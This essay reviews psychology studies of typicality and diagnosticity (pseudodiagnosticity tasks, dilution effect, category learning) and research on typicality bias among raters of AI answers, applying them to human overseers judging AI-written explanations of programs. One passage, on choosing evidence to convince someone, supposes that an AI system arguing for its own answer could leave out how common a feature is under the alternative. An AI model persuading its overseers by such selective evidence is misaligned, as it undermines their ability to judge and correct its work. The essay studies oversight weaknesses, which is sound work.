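The same article describes an experiment by Gluck and Bower that bears on this more directly. People learned to diagnose two diseases from four symptoms, with feedback after each of 250 patients. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards they estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rarer disease, and their estimates depended entirely on how diagnostic the symptom was, as if the two diseases were equally common. For a symptom three times as frequent among patients with the rarer disease as among those with the common one, the right answer would be 50%, but ignoring the base rates gives 75%. The experimenters controlled how often each symptom went with each disease, so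 they could measure diagnosticity instead of assuming it. People had learned diagnosticity rather well but left out the base rates.

But those people had 250 corrected cases to learn from, while an overseer may never find out which accepted programs were wrong. Kahneman and Tversky also say that when experiments state the base rates explicitly, people generally underweight them but do not ignore them.

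### Representativeness as a likelihood ratio

Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, made the likelihood-ratio reading exact. They define how representative some data d is of a hypothesis h as

R(d, h) = log [ P(d | h) ÷ P(d | not h) ]

which is the quantity Good called the weight of evidence. As with any composite hypothesis, the bottom half averages over the alternatives to h.

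Their example is five flips of a coin. Five heads in a row seems less representative of a fair coin than a mixed sequence such as HHTHT, although a fair coin produces each of them 1 time in 32. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the coin is fair, a 5% chance that it is two-headed, and a 5% chance that it is weighted to give 60% heads. The two unfair coins produce five heads with an average probability of 54%, and HHTHT with an average probability of 1.7%. The likelihood ratio in favour of a fair coin is therefore about 0.06 for five heads and 1.8 for the mixed sequence, with natural logarithms of −2.85 and 0.59. The ratios differ only because the unfair coins are much more likely to produce five heads than HHTHT.

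Tenenbaum and Griffiths object to explaining representativeness by similarity alone, because similarity depends on which features count and how much. Many divorces may make someone similar to a Hollywood actress because marital status carries a lot of weight in that comparison. But it presumably carries that weight because many divorces set actresses apart from other people. A likelihood ratio can explain the weight by measuring that difference, whereas an explanation based on similarity alone is circular.

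Tenenbaum and Griffiths's data are less decisive than their argument. They asked 278 students how representative sequences of eight flips were of four kinds of coin. The likelihood ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings, and a model based on similarity had a correlation of 0.92, though with more adjustable parameters. For a set of judgments about mammals, the best similarity model did slightly better than the likelihood ratio, with 0.88 against 0.80, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that both accounts may be right, in that people judge by similarity and the likelihood ratio explains why this usually works. If so, judging by similarity should stop working when similarity and the likelihood ratio diverge, as they do when an overseer reads a fluent explanation of a wrong program.

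### When the likelihood ratio answers the wrong question

A likelihood ratio is the right thing to use when the feature is known and the category is in doubt. It is the wrong thing to use when the category is known and someone wants to know how common a feature is. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, argue that people make this second mistake all the time. They call a type representative of a group when this ratio is high:

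P(type | group) ÷ P(type | comparison group)

Representative types come to mind first, so people give them too much weight. In one version of the model, people's beliefs are

believed share of a type ∝ true share × (ratio)^θ

rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%. The number θ says how strong the distortion is, and with θ = 0 beliefs are accurate. About 10% of Irish people have red hair. If 1% of the comparison group do (an assumed figure), the ratio is 10, and someone with θ = 0.5 would believe that 27% of Irish people are red-haired. With θ = 1 it would be 55%. Against a comparison group with just as many redheads, the distortion would vanish.

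Bordalo and colleagues distinguish this from confusing the two conditional probabilities. The Irish are a tiny part of the world's population, so the probability that a red-haired person is Irish is very small. If people gave that probability when asked how likely an Irish person is to have red hair, they would guess too low, but they actually guess too high.

The distortion depends on the comparison group. Bordalo and colleagues tested this in the laboratory with groups of ordinary objects. They kept one group the same and changed the group shown beside it, so that some types became distinctive. People's estimates for the unchanged group shifted towards those types. Survey data on American politics also fit the model. People exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and do so more where the ratios are more extreme.

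Tenenbaum and Griffiths used the same ratio but applied it to judgments of what is a good example, and did not consider whether it distorts beliefs about how common things are. An overseer subject to this distortion would notice that some feature distinguishes correct programs, come to believe that nearly all correct programs have it, and then treat its absence as much stronger evidence against a program than it is.

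People think of Floridians as elderly because the over-65s are the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the country. But only about 17% of Floridians are that old, and Florida's age distribution is very similar to the rest of the country's, so being over 65 describes Floridians poorly and is weak evidence that someone comes from Florida. Bordalo and colleagues find that stereotypes mislead most when two groups are alike and differ mainly in unusual types. Similarly, when correct and wrong programs come with nearly identical explanations, some feature will still differ more than the others, and an overseer may rely on it even though its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

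### Matching the suspect

Forensic scientists have had to work out precisely how resemblance and rarity combine. Suppose a footprint at a burglary matches a suspect's shoe in every visible respect. If the shoe is the country's most popular trainer in the most common size, many other people could have left the print. The same match on a handmade boot would be much stronger evidence.

Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, show what goes wrong when an examiner scores only the similarity. The proper ratio is

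likelihood ratio = f(measurement | suspect) ÷ f(measurement | relevant population)

where f is a probability density, the equivalent of a probability for continuous measurements. The top half reflects similarity to the suspect. The bottom half reflects what forensic scientists call typicality, which is how common such a measurement is in the population. (The word is confusing here, because in this sense a typical trace makes weaker evidence.)

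In their simulation, measurements across the population average 0, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, and measurements from any one person vary around that person's own average with a standard deviation of 1. Exact matches are all equally close, but the likelihood ratio is 2.2 for a suspect whose average is 0, 3.3 for one whose average is 2 and, by the same formula, 11 for one whose average is 4. For the suspect at 2, a measurement of 2.5 is stronger evidence than an exact match. It is a little less similar to the suspect but rarer in the population, and its ratio is 3.7.

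Morrison (2025), in *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios*, argues that forensic scientists should stop using methods based on similarity scores, because these do not take account of typicality. *Common or specific source, features or scores* (2024) had already rejected earlier claims of this kind, arguing that scores are usable and that the choice of ratio depends only on what information is available. An examiner who knows only that a pair scored 8 out of 10 can still compare how often same-source and different-source pairs score 8. That ratio will be the same for the trainer and the boot. It is legitimate if the examiner does not know which shoe it was, but an examiner who knows the shoe and still uses this ratio wastes that information.

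An overseer who compares an explanation with a mental picture of good explanations is like the examiner who has only a similarity score. The overseer doesn't know how often explanations of wrong programs would fit that picture equally well. These results are about statistics and do not show whether people take rarity into account without help.

### When a typical example is better evidence

Typicality is sometimes the right thing to look for. *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, by Rein, Goldwater and Markman, describes a 1990 study by Osherson and colleagues in which over 90% of people said that learning robins have more potassium in their blood than humans is a better reason to think all birds do than learning the same about penguins. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Rips, in which people who heard that sparrows on an island had a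 disease guessed that 32% of the geese had it too. When the diseased birds were eagles, the guess was 17%, although eagles are about as similar to geese as sparrows are.

A small example shows why this can be sound. Suppose that 90% of bird species are ordinary birds like robins and 10% are penguins, and that a property is equally likely to belong to all birds, to ordinary birds only, or to penguins only. If robins have the property, it can't belong to penguins only, so most birds must have it. If penguins have it, there is only a 50% chance that most birds do. The finding about robins is more diagnostic of birds in general because robins are typical, meaning that more birds are like them.

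The example also shows that the strength of evidence depends on the exact question. For the claim that literally all birds have the property, robins and penguins are equally good evidence, since either finding leaves a 50% chance that the claim is true. People who prefer the robin argument may be reading "all birds" as "birds in general", which is a natural enough reading.

Rein and colleagues tested whether people generalise from typical members of a category because they are typical or because they are close to the average. This is hard to tell from robins, because the most typical birds are also close to the average bird. In other categories the two differ. The average diet food has a middling number of calories and tastes mediocre, whereas the best example would have no calories and taste wonderful. The researchers gave 46 students descriptions of average and ideal members of 24 categories.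 In categories defined by a role, such as predators, gifts and pets, the students rated the ideal members as slightly better examples (6.9 against 6.6 on an 11-point scale). But when they estimated how many other members would share some new property, their estimates were higher for the average members (6.1 against 5.2), so closeness to the average supported the generalisation.

"Good explanation" could well be a category like diet food, where people have an ideal in mind. An explanation might then seem typical either because it resembles ordinary good explanations or because it is close to the ideal. A measure such as the probability a language model assigns to the text would probably capture only the first kind of typicality.

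Several typical examples can also make a poor sample. Tenenbaum and Griffiths asked 135 students how representative various sets of three birds were of birds in general. Robins were the most representative birds individually, but a set of three robins scored only 5.1 out of 10, compared with 5.3 for a robin, an ostrich and a penguin, and 6.3 for a robin, an eagle and a seagull. Three robins are what one would expect if the category were robins rather than birds. A developer who tests the holiday-pay program only on full-time employees with standard hours has the same problem, even though each employee is typical.

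### Four kinds of evidence

A feature can be typical of explanations of correct programs, diagnostic, both, or neither. The table gives an invented example of each combination, where "typical" means common when the program is correct. The clear layout is feature T from the earlier example. Feature D, the report on one unusual employee, falls between the first and third rows because 60% of explanations of correct programs have it.

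The last two columns show how two overseers would react, one judging purely by resemblance and the other purely by the likelihood ratio. They agree on the first and last rows, so an experiment that uses only those kinds of evidence cannot show which way people judge. It also has to include familiar features that wrong programs also have, or unfamiliar features that wrong programs lack.

| Kind of evidence | Example | If correct | If wrong | Likelihood ratio | Reassuring by resemblance? | Reassuring by likelihood ratio? |
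|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and diagnostic | The program passes tests that the payroll office wrote | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Typical, not diagnostic | Clear layout and the usual vocabulary | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | Yes | Barely |
| Atypical but diagnostic | The explanation points out a real contradiction in the policy document | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | No | Yes |
| Atypical, not diagnostic | The explanation takes the form of questions and answers | 3% | 3% | 1 | No | No |

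## Whether people look for and use evidence that discriminates

To judge an explanation by its likelihood ratio, an overseer has to know, or at least wonder, how often explanations of wrong programs share its features. Since the late 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people ask for this kind of information when they have the chance. The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and none of them judged the work of an AI system.

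### The pseudodiagnosticity task

Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan (1993) used a typical version of the task, which *A Rarity Heuristic for Hypothesis Testing* (Feeney, Evans and Venn, 2000) reprints. In it, your sister owns either a car X or a car Y, and you can't remember which. You remember that it does over 25 miles per gallon and has had no major mechanical problems in two years. You then learn that 65% of car Xs do over 25 miles per gallon. Before deciding which car it is, you may see one of the three missing percentages.

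| | Car X | Car Y |
|---|---|---|
| Does over 25 miles per gallon | 65% (given) | B |
| No major mechanical problems in two years | C | D |

B gives you the percentage of car Ys that do over 25 miles per gallon, which completes a likelihood ratio. If that figure is 25%, your sister's mileage favours X by a factor of 2.6, but if it is 90%, her mileage slightly favours Y. C gives you a second percentage for car X, but no figure for car Y to compare either one with. 59% of people chose C, 28% chose B and 13% chose D.

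Doherty, Mynatt, Tweney and Schiavo introduced the task in 1979 with a story about an archaeological find. Most of their participants also asked for more facts about the hypothesis they already knew something about. The researchers concluded that people "actively chose irrelevant information" and called this choice pseudodiagnostic, because people treat a percentage as evidence without knowing the matching percentage for the other hypothesis.

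Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981) used a similar story, in which people had to work out which of two islands a pot came from. Peeling off a label represented phoning one island's museum, and revealed what percentage of that island's pots had some characteristic. On one page, the labels covered the figures for wide mouths, which were 61% of Coral Island's pots and 66% of Shell Island's. Anyone who peeled off only the Coral Island label might have counted a wide mouth as evidence for Coral Island, when it very slightly favours Shell Island.

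Training in diagnosis doesn't seem to make people much more likely to look for evidence that discriminates. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1982 experiment in which Kern and Doherty gave 65 advanced medical students two diagnosis problems. In one, a patient on an island had a fever and a rash, and was equally likely to have either of two invented diseases. The students learned that 84% of people with disease A get a rash. Only 11 of the 65 chose in both problems to find out how common the same symptom was in the other disease. If everyone had chosen at random, about 7 would have done so.

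When Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan changed the given percentage from 65% to 35%, most people chose the diagnostic cell, B. They explained this by proposing that people can think about only one hypothesis at a time. On their account, a high figure for car X makes people think about X and ask for more information about it, while a low figure makes them think about Y.

These experiments measure whether people look for diagnostic evidence, but not whether they prefer typical evidence. Someone who chooses C prefers to learn more about a favoured hypothesis, which is different from preferring evidence that looks familiar.

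### Is the usual choice a mistake?

For thirty years almost everyone accepted that B was the only sensible choice. In 2009 Crupi and colleagues argued that C is better whenever what you already know makes car X the more likely answer. They assume that you want to name the right car, that the two features are independent among Xs and among Ys, and that you know nothing about the missing percentages.

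Suppose that each missing percentage is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, whatever the others are, and that there are 4,000 sisters, half with car X and half with car Y. Of the 2,000 with car X, 65% get good mileage, and on average half of those have had no mechanical problems, so 650 have a car like your sister's. Of the 2,000 with car Y, half get good mileage and on average half of those have had no problems, which leaves 500. If you guess X before looking at any missing percentage, you will be right in 650 of these 1,150 cases, or 57%. The table shows what happens if you look at C or B first.

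| What you see | Cases with car X | Cases with car Y | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is 90% | 585 | 250 | X |
| C is 10% | 65 | 250 | Y |
| B is 90% | 325 | 450 | Y |
| B is 10% | 325 | 50 | X |

You will guess right in 585 + 250 = 835 cases (73%) after looking at C, and in 450 + 325 = 775 cases (67%) after looking at B. C is more useful because a percentage about a car changes the number of cases with that car, and the change is larger for the car that already has more cases. C can change the number of Xs between 65 and 585, while B can change the number of Ys only between 50 and 450.

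Crupi and colleagues let each missing percentage take any value from 0 to 100% with equal probability, which makes the differences smaller. Looking at C raises the chance of naming the right car from 57% to 65%, and looking at B raises it to 62%. When the given figure is 35%, car Y is more likely before looking at either, and B becomes the better choice, with a 66% chance of naming the right car compared with 62% for C. People's choices switched in the same way in 1993.

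Two other results contradict the original analysis more directly. The given percentage is informative even without the matching percentage for car Y, since it raises the probability of car X from 50% to 57%. D, which the original analysis treats as worthless, is exactly as useful as B. Your sister's car has both features, so the probability that it is a car Y depends on B multiplied by D, and you know equally little about each.

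People's choices do not always match the best choice. In a 1988 study by Wolf, Gruppen and Billi, 58% of young doctors chose the equivalent of B on a problem where the equivalent of C was slightly better. Crupi and colleagues also do not claim that people do these calculations. People may just ask about whichever hypothesis seems more likely so far, which happens to work well in this task. If so, the usual result is about equally likely whether or not people understand diagnosticity, so it is very weak evidence on the question the task was meant to answer.

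Two of the task's inventors and a colleague replied in 2010. They used the whole range of probabilities that the known figures allow, and concluded that B is diagnostic after all, while choosing C or D increases uncertainty.

If you know only that 65% of car Xs get the good mileage, the probability that the car is an X could be anywhere from 39% to 100%, because you don't know the figure for car Ys. Learning B, the mileage figure for car Ys, reduces this range to a single number. If you instead learn C, that 60% of car Xs have had no mechanical problems, you have a second feature with an unknown figure for Ys, and the range widens to between 28% and 100%.

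But this comparison leaves out the mechanical record when you choose B and includes it when you choose C. If you include it both times, the probability of car X could still be anything from 0 to 100% after you learn B, because you don't know how reliable either car is. After you learn C, it is at least 28%. So the argument from ranges seems to favour B only if you ignore half of what you remember about the car.

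Researchers still disagree about how to treat an unknown percentage. Averaging over every possible value requires an assumption about how likely each value is, and for an invented disease the only basis for that assumption is ignorance. The two sides may also have different goals. An overseer who must accept or reject a program today wants the best chance of being right, which is the goal Crupi and colleagues assume. An overseer who wants to know how diagnostic a particular feature is, perhaps because it will appear in hundreds of later explanations, needs both halves of its likelihood ratio.

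### Rare features

People often have some idea of the missing percentage. Nearly all cars have radios, so there is little point in asking how many car Ys have one. Feeney, Evans and Clibbens (1997), in *Probabilities, Utilities and Hypothesis Testing*, analysed a version of the task with yes or no answers. If your sister's car has a radio and you know that car Xs have radios, asking whether car Ys have them identifies her car only if the answer is no. The chance of a no is 10% when 90% of cars have the feature, but 70% when only 30% have it, as with a top speed of over 140 miles per hour. Asking about car Ys is therefore a much better choice when the feature is rare.

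People respond to how rare a feature is. Feeney and colleagues gave 187 students four problems each, with a given figure of either 10% or 80%. When 80% of car Xs (or houses, or engineers) had a common feature, students chose C 63% of the time. When 80% had a rare one, such as a top speed of over 165 miles per hour, they chose C only 44% of the time. In related work, people were more confident in a hypothesis when the facts supporting it were rare. This is reasonable, because a fact that is rare in general is probably rare under the alternative hypothesis too.

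The students were less good at noticing when rarity stopped being informative. If only 10% of car Xs can do 165 miles per hour, you would expect a similar figure for car Ys, so B is less informative than when the figure for X is 80%. Yet students chose C at almost the same rate in both cases (42% and 44%).

A second experiment described both cars as sports cars, for which high top speeds are ordinary. Students still chose C less often for the "rare" features than for the common ones (47% vs. 54%). Feeney and colleagues conclude that people treat rare features as informative regardless of context. That conclusion is a bit strong, because the gap between common and rare features shrank from 19 percentage points to 7 when the cars became sports cars. The difference was not statistically significant, but 104 new participants may have been too few to detect it.

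If people do use a fixed rule, it could mislead someone reviewing a program. A human colleague would rarely cite the exact policy clause behind each calculation, so an explanation that did would impress the reviewer. An AI system might cite clauses in every explanation, including those for wrong programs.

Besides rarity, relevance may also direct people's attention. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2011) reports that the relevance of the first feature determines whether people make the diagnostic choice. It also cites earlier findings that people search more diagnostically when choosing between two courses of action than between two hypotheses. This is mildly encouraging, because accepting or rejecting a program is a choice of action.

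### When both percentages are in view

In a 1986 experiment by Skov and Sherman, people imagined visiting a planet inhabited by Gloms and Fizos. They had to find out which kind an invisible creature was by asking it about two features. They could see how common each feature was in both groups. For example, 68% of Gloms and 72% of Fizos have gills, while 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops.

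People strongly preferred the questions that best discriminated between the two groups of creatures. Asking about hula hoops gives a 70% chance of identifying a creature's group correctly, compared with 52% for asking about gills, even though gills are far more typical of both groups. This is fairly direct evidence that people chose a diagnostic feature over a common one. They also preferred a discriminating question likely to count against their hypothesis over a weak one likely to support it.

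Doherty and colleagues think Skov and Sherman's task differs from the car problem mainly in who pairs the percentages. Skov and Sherman displayed them in pairs, so people picked a whole pair by picking a feature. In the car problem, people have to realise for themselves that the figure for car Y matters. Chadwick and Doherty used the same story about Gloms and Fizos for both kinds of task. People made diagnostic choices when the percentages were paired for them and pseudodiagnostic ones when they were not, so the story does not explain the difference.

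In a 1987 study by Trope and Mackie, people thought up diagnostic questions only when the researchers told them what the rival category was.

Crupi's objection applies to tasks that force people to choose one fact over another. In a 1983 study, Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff avoided this by asking people which facts were relevant. In one problem, someone at a party is either a professor or a business executive, and belongs to the Bear's Club. To work out the person's profession, you need to know what percentage of the professors at the party belong to the club and what percentage of the executives do. Depending on the wording, between 34.5% and 78% of people recognised that the figure for executives was relevant. Many people therefore missed the importance of the alternative even when they didn't have to choose between facts.

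The direction of reasoning may also matter. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports one study of medical professionals and two of undergraduates, in which people neglected alternative causes when predicting an effect from a cause, but not when inferring a cause from its effect. An overseer who reads an explanation and asks what kind of program produced it is reasoning from effect to cause. An overseer who assumes the program is correct and asks whether the explanation is what one would expect is reasoning from cause to effect, and may overlook that an incorrect program could have produced the same explanation.

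### Choosing evidence to convince someone else

Doherty and colleagues ran five experiments with 567 students. The first tested whether people avoid B in the car problem because they assume that the figures for X and Y must add up to 100%, which would make B redundant. Even with a prominent note in the instructions that this was not so, only 45 of 155 students made the diagnostic choice. The second experiment used words instead of percentages, and students preferred C to B by almost five to one. This result isn't evidence of a bias, because C was the better choice there. Either answer to it could settle the matter.

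The last three experiments removed the uncertainty by telling students that the creature they had met was a Glom. Students then had to choose the facts that would best convince a colleague of this. Of the 316 students, 60% chose no pair of percentages from which the colleague could calculate a likelihood ratio, 17% chose one pair, and 22% chose two, the maximum.

Students did somewhat better when the first feature they saw was about equally common in both groups (85% of Gloms and 88% of Fizos). About 30% of them then chose two complete pairs, compared with 15% of those who first saw a feature that differed between the groups. Seeing a common but useless feature seems to have reminded some students to check the other group.

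In the final experiment, 62 students could see every percentage and chose four of the eight to take back to a sceptical colleague. The likelihood ratios below follow from the percentages.

| Feature of the creature | Gloms | Fizos | Likelihood ratio for Glom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 35% | 2.4 |
| Second | 92% | 68% | 1.4 |
| Third | 41% | 7% | 5.9 |
| Fourth | 75% | 68% | 1.1 |

The third feature is the least common among Gloms but by far the best evidence that something is a Glom. Students who chose complete pairs mostly recognised this kind of difference, since 39 of the 44 pairs they chose were for the first or third feature. But only 14 students chose two pairs. 18 students made the most popular selection, which was the 85%, 92% and 75% for Gloms and the 7% for Fizos. This selection gives the colleague no complete pair, and it leaves out the 41% that makes the third feature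 such strong evidence.

Doherty and colleagues count this as a failure to understand diagnosticity, but it is an excellent way to convince someone. Suppose the colleague knows that the creature has all four features, starts with even odds, and treats each missing percentage as equally likely to take any value, as Crupi and colleagues do. The popular selection would move this colleague further than any other four figures, to odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of a Glom. The two best pairs would give odds of only 14 to 1, and the correct odds given the full table are 21 to 1.

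The students presumably didn't work this out and may just have picked large numbers for Gloms and a small one for Fizos, but the effect on the colleague is the same. Someone who wants to convince you has a good reason to leave out how common a feature is under the alternative, and if you guess an average value for it, you will be more confident than the evidence warrants. An AI system arguing for its own answer is in the same position as these students.

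### Facts that should make no difference

A sharper test is to add a fact with no diagnostic value and see whether people's judgments change. In 1981 Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported that adding useless details about a person weakened the predictions people made about that person's behaviour from useful category information. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. It seems to show that people average useful and useless information, so that any irrelevant detail will weaken a judgment.

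In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart (2000) found a different explanation in two experiments. Irrelevant details affect predictions by changing how well the person seems to fit the category. The details in the 1981 study happened to make people seem less typical, which weakened predictions. Details that make a person seem more typical strengthen predictions, and neutral details don't change them.

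As an invented example, suppose you are predicting whether an accountant keeps careful household records. Learning that he plays the drums in a punk band might make you less sure, and learning that he wears grey suits might make you more sure, even if neither has anything to do with record-keeping. This is much closer than the car problem to the behaviour that worries people about AI oversight, because a detail's typicality changes the judgment even though the detail has no diagnostic value. Similarly, a familiar but irrelevant paragraph about file formats could make the developer more confident in the holiday-pay program's calculations.

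This is an error only if the details really are useless. An unusual accountant may well differ from other accountants in other ways too, and people may be relying on that.

The law provides a cleaner case because it specifies which features define a crime. In 1991 the psychologist Vicki Smith studied the ideas of crimes that ordinary people bring to a jury. People's prototypes of crimes include features that the law does not require, such as a ransom demand in a kidnapping, and these prototypes influence their verdicts. A juror who hesitates over a kidnapping because there was no ransom demand is judging by typicality, even though the legal definition gives a clear answer. But these jurors are deciding whether known facts fit a definition, not whether uncertain facts are true, so the result concerns typicality and legal criteria more than likelihood ratios.

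### How people learned the category

Chin-Parker and Ross (2002), in *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference*, used invented categories to separate typicality from diagnosticity. Students learned about two kinds of cartoon bug, each with five features such as legs, tails and antennae. Each kind had a prototype, and every bug they studied differed from its prototype in one feature. The two prototypes shared two features, which appeared in 80% of both kinds of bug, so they were typical but had a likelihood ratio of 1. Each prototype's other three features appeared in 80% of its own kind and 20% of the other, so they distinguished the two kinds with a likelihood ratio of 4.

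Half the students learned by classification. They saw a bug, said which kind it was, and found out whether they were right. The rest learned by inference. They saw a bug with its name but one feature missing, and had to choose the right feature. Both groups studied the same bugs and had to reach the same standard. Afterwards, students in the second experiment rated how typical various bugs were on a scale from 1 to 7.

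| Features that match the prototype | Learned by classification | Learned by inference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 distinguishing, 2 shared | 5.92 | 6.06 |
| 3 distinguishing, 1 shared | 5.98 | 5.24 |
| 3 distinguishing, 0 shared | 5.88 | 4.63 |
| 2 distinguishing, 2 shared | 4.39 | 4.98 |
| 2 distinguishing, 1 shared | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 1 distinguishing, 2 shared | 2.93 | 3.66 |

The students who learned by classification ignored the shared features. They gave a bug with all three distinguishing features about 5.9 whether it had both shared features or neither. Students who learned by inference took both kinds of feature into account. Typicality and diagnosticity conflict in the third and fourth rows, where the bug with no shared features has more distinguishing features but matches the prototype less closely overall. Classification learners scored that bug higher than the other, at 5.88 to 4.39,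 while inference learners scored it slightly lower, at 4.63 to 4.98.

In the first experiment, students chose the more typical of two bugs. When they had to choose between closeness to the prototype and distinguishing features, classification learners chose the bug closer to the prototype 35% of the time and inference learners 57%. That difference was only marginally significant, although the two groups' confidence ratings differed more clearly. The samples were small, with 40 students in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

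What people consider typical therefore depends on how they learned the category. People who practised telling two kinds of thing apart think of a typical member mostly in terms of what distinguishes it, while people who practised filling in the missing features of one kind think of all the features its members usually have.

In Chin-Parker and Ross's experiments, inference learners only filled in features that matched the prototype. Sweller and Hayes (2010), in *More than one kind of inference*, found that people who filled in both typical and atypical features learned about both, much as classification learners did. People focused mainly on typical features only when they practised on no others, so the narrow focus may come from what they practised on rather than from inference itself.

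Research on medical diagnosis supports the same conclusion. In *Taking Into Account the Strength of an Alternative Hypothesis* (McKenzie, 1998) and in earlier experiments by Klayman and Brown, some people learned about two illnesses separately and others learned about them together. The people who learned about them together were more likely to treat a symptom of one illness as relevant to the other.

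Most developers probably learn what a good explanation looks like by reading and writing them, often with a template to fill in, which resembles inference learning from typical examples. A developer who had spent a month sorting explanations into those of correct and incorrect programs, with feedback each time, might have a very different idea of a typical good one. (Nobody in these studies did this, and explanations have far more features than cartoon bugs.)

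### When people follow typicality

People do not always follow typicality when it conflicts with diagnosticity. Skov and Sherman's participants chose the discriminating question over the one about a common feature, and Chin-Parker and Ross's classification learners disregarded typical features that did not discriminate. Both groups saw the alternative category, in Skov and Sherman's study as a second column of percentages and in Chin-Parker and Ross's as a second kind of bug, with feedback on every guess.

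The claim is better supported when people have learned one category mostly from its own typical members, or when a detail changes how well something fits a category they already have in mind. People are also likely to often fail to ask about the alternative when they have to think of it themselves. The best evidence for this is the students who didn't see the relevance of the executives at the party. The car problem is much better known, but it is weaker evidence because not asking may be the right decision there.

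An overseer reading an AI system's explanation is usually in this weaker position, without figures for how often wrong programs come with similar explanations. This suggests that typicality will influence the overseer's judgment a good deal, but the prediction comes from experiments with invented creatures and islands, where the researchers could set the percentages. Usually nobody has measured these percentages for real explanations.

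## Whether raters of AI answers prefer typical text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined raters' recorded choices and found that raters favoured more typical AI answers. The researchers call this preference typicality bias. They expected it because psychologists have found that people come to like what they see often and tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better.

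### Measuring the preference

As their measure of typicality, Zhang and colleagues used the probability that a base model gives to an answer. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text but has had no training as an assistant. It generally gives higher probabilities to conventional answers than to odd ones. Their model of a rating is

reward = true utility + α × log(probability of the answer)

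plus some noise that is the same for every answer to a given question. If α is zero, only true utility matters. If α is positive, the more probable of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in rated correctness, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM.

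These values refer to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one). Among the matched pairs, an answer one standard deviation more probable than the other would get the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time. The published figures imply that a standard deviation is about 0.6, which means the more probable answer's tokens are about 1.8 times as probable on average. So a large difference in typicality goes with a fairly small difference in ratings.

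Zhang and colleagues also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often raters preferred the more probable answer. Across five base models, the rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no preference. The lowest rates were for people's ratings of summaries, and 51.6% is within the margin of error of 50%. The counts do not adjust for correctness, so they include any pairs in which the more probable answer won because it was right.

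GPT-4 did the rating in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback. The rates there (57.5% to 60.2%) were about the same as for the human ratings in HelpSteer's successor (56.2% to 60.8%), which slightly weakens an explanation based on human psychology. GPT-4 may have learned the preference from human ratings in its training. But GPT-4 and the human raters could also both be responding to a quality that probable answers have more of, such as coherence.

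### From a slight preference to the same joke every time

Zhang and colleagues use typicality bias to explain mode collapse, in which a trained model gives nearly the same answer every time. In one of their examples, a model answered five separate requests for a joke about cars with the same joke about a flat tyre.

In RLHF, a number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the base model. The best balance between reward and penalty has a known form:

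trained probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The reward contains α × log(base probability). Dividing that by β and taking the exponential gives the base probability raised to the power α/β, which combines with the base probability already there:

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true utility ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which moves probability towards answers that were already probable. Suppose two equally funny jokes have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7. The odds in favour of the first joke rise from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so the trained model produces it 94% of the time.

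In this model, a better answer can still win even if it is less probable. The less probable joke would match its rival if its true utility were higher by (α + β) × log 1.5, or 0.27. Under the usual model of paired ratings, unbiased raters would then prefer it 57% of the time. If the rival were 100 times as probable, unbiased raters would have to prefer the less probable joke 96% of the time for it to match.

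These figures depend on how log-probability is scaled. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If both jokes are 20 tokens long, the difference between their total log-probabilities is 20 times the difference between their averages, so the equivalent α is 0.57 ÷ 20, or about 0.03. That makes γ about 1.3, and the first joke's probability rises from 60% to 63% instead of to 94%. For answers of 200 tokens, γ would be only 1.03. Any positive α sharpens the distribution, but the measured α seems too small to explain a model that tells one joke five times.

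There is also evidence that some of the narrowing happens before any rating, and so cannot be explained by typicality bias in ratings. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two families of small open models write stories after each stage of their training, and used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising each story was. For the Zephyr family, stories became 25% less surprising per token after the stage in which the model imitates example answers, and were still 24% less surprising after the stage that uses preferences. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9% and 7%.

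Predictability is not quite the same as a lack of variety, however, and researchers disagree about whether and when models lose variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce more varied text than the text they should match.

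Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, asks the model for several answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. According to the conference abstract of *Verbalized Sampling*, the method relieves the pressure to produce a single typical answer. It works without retraining, so the trained model must still be able to produce the variety. It would presumably work whatever had caused the collapse in diversity, so its success is weak evidence that raters caused it.

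### Typical answers and true answers

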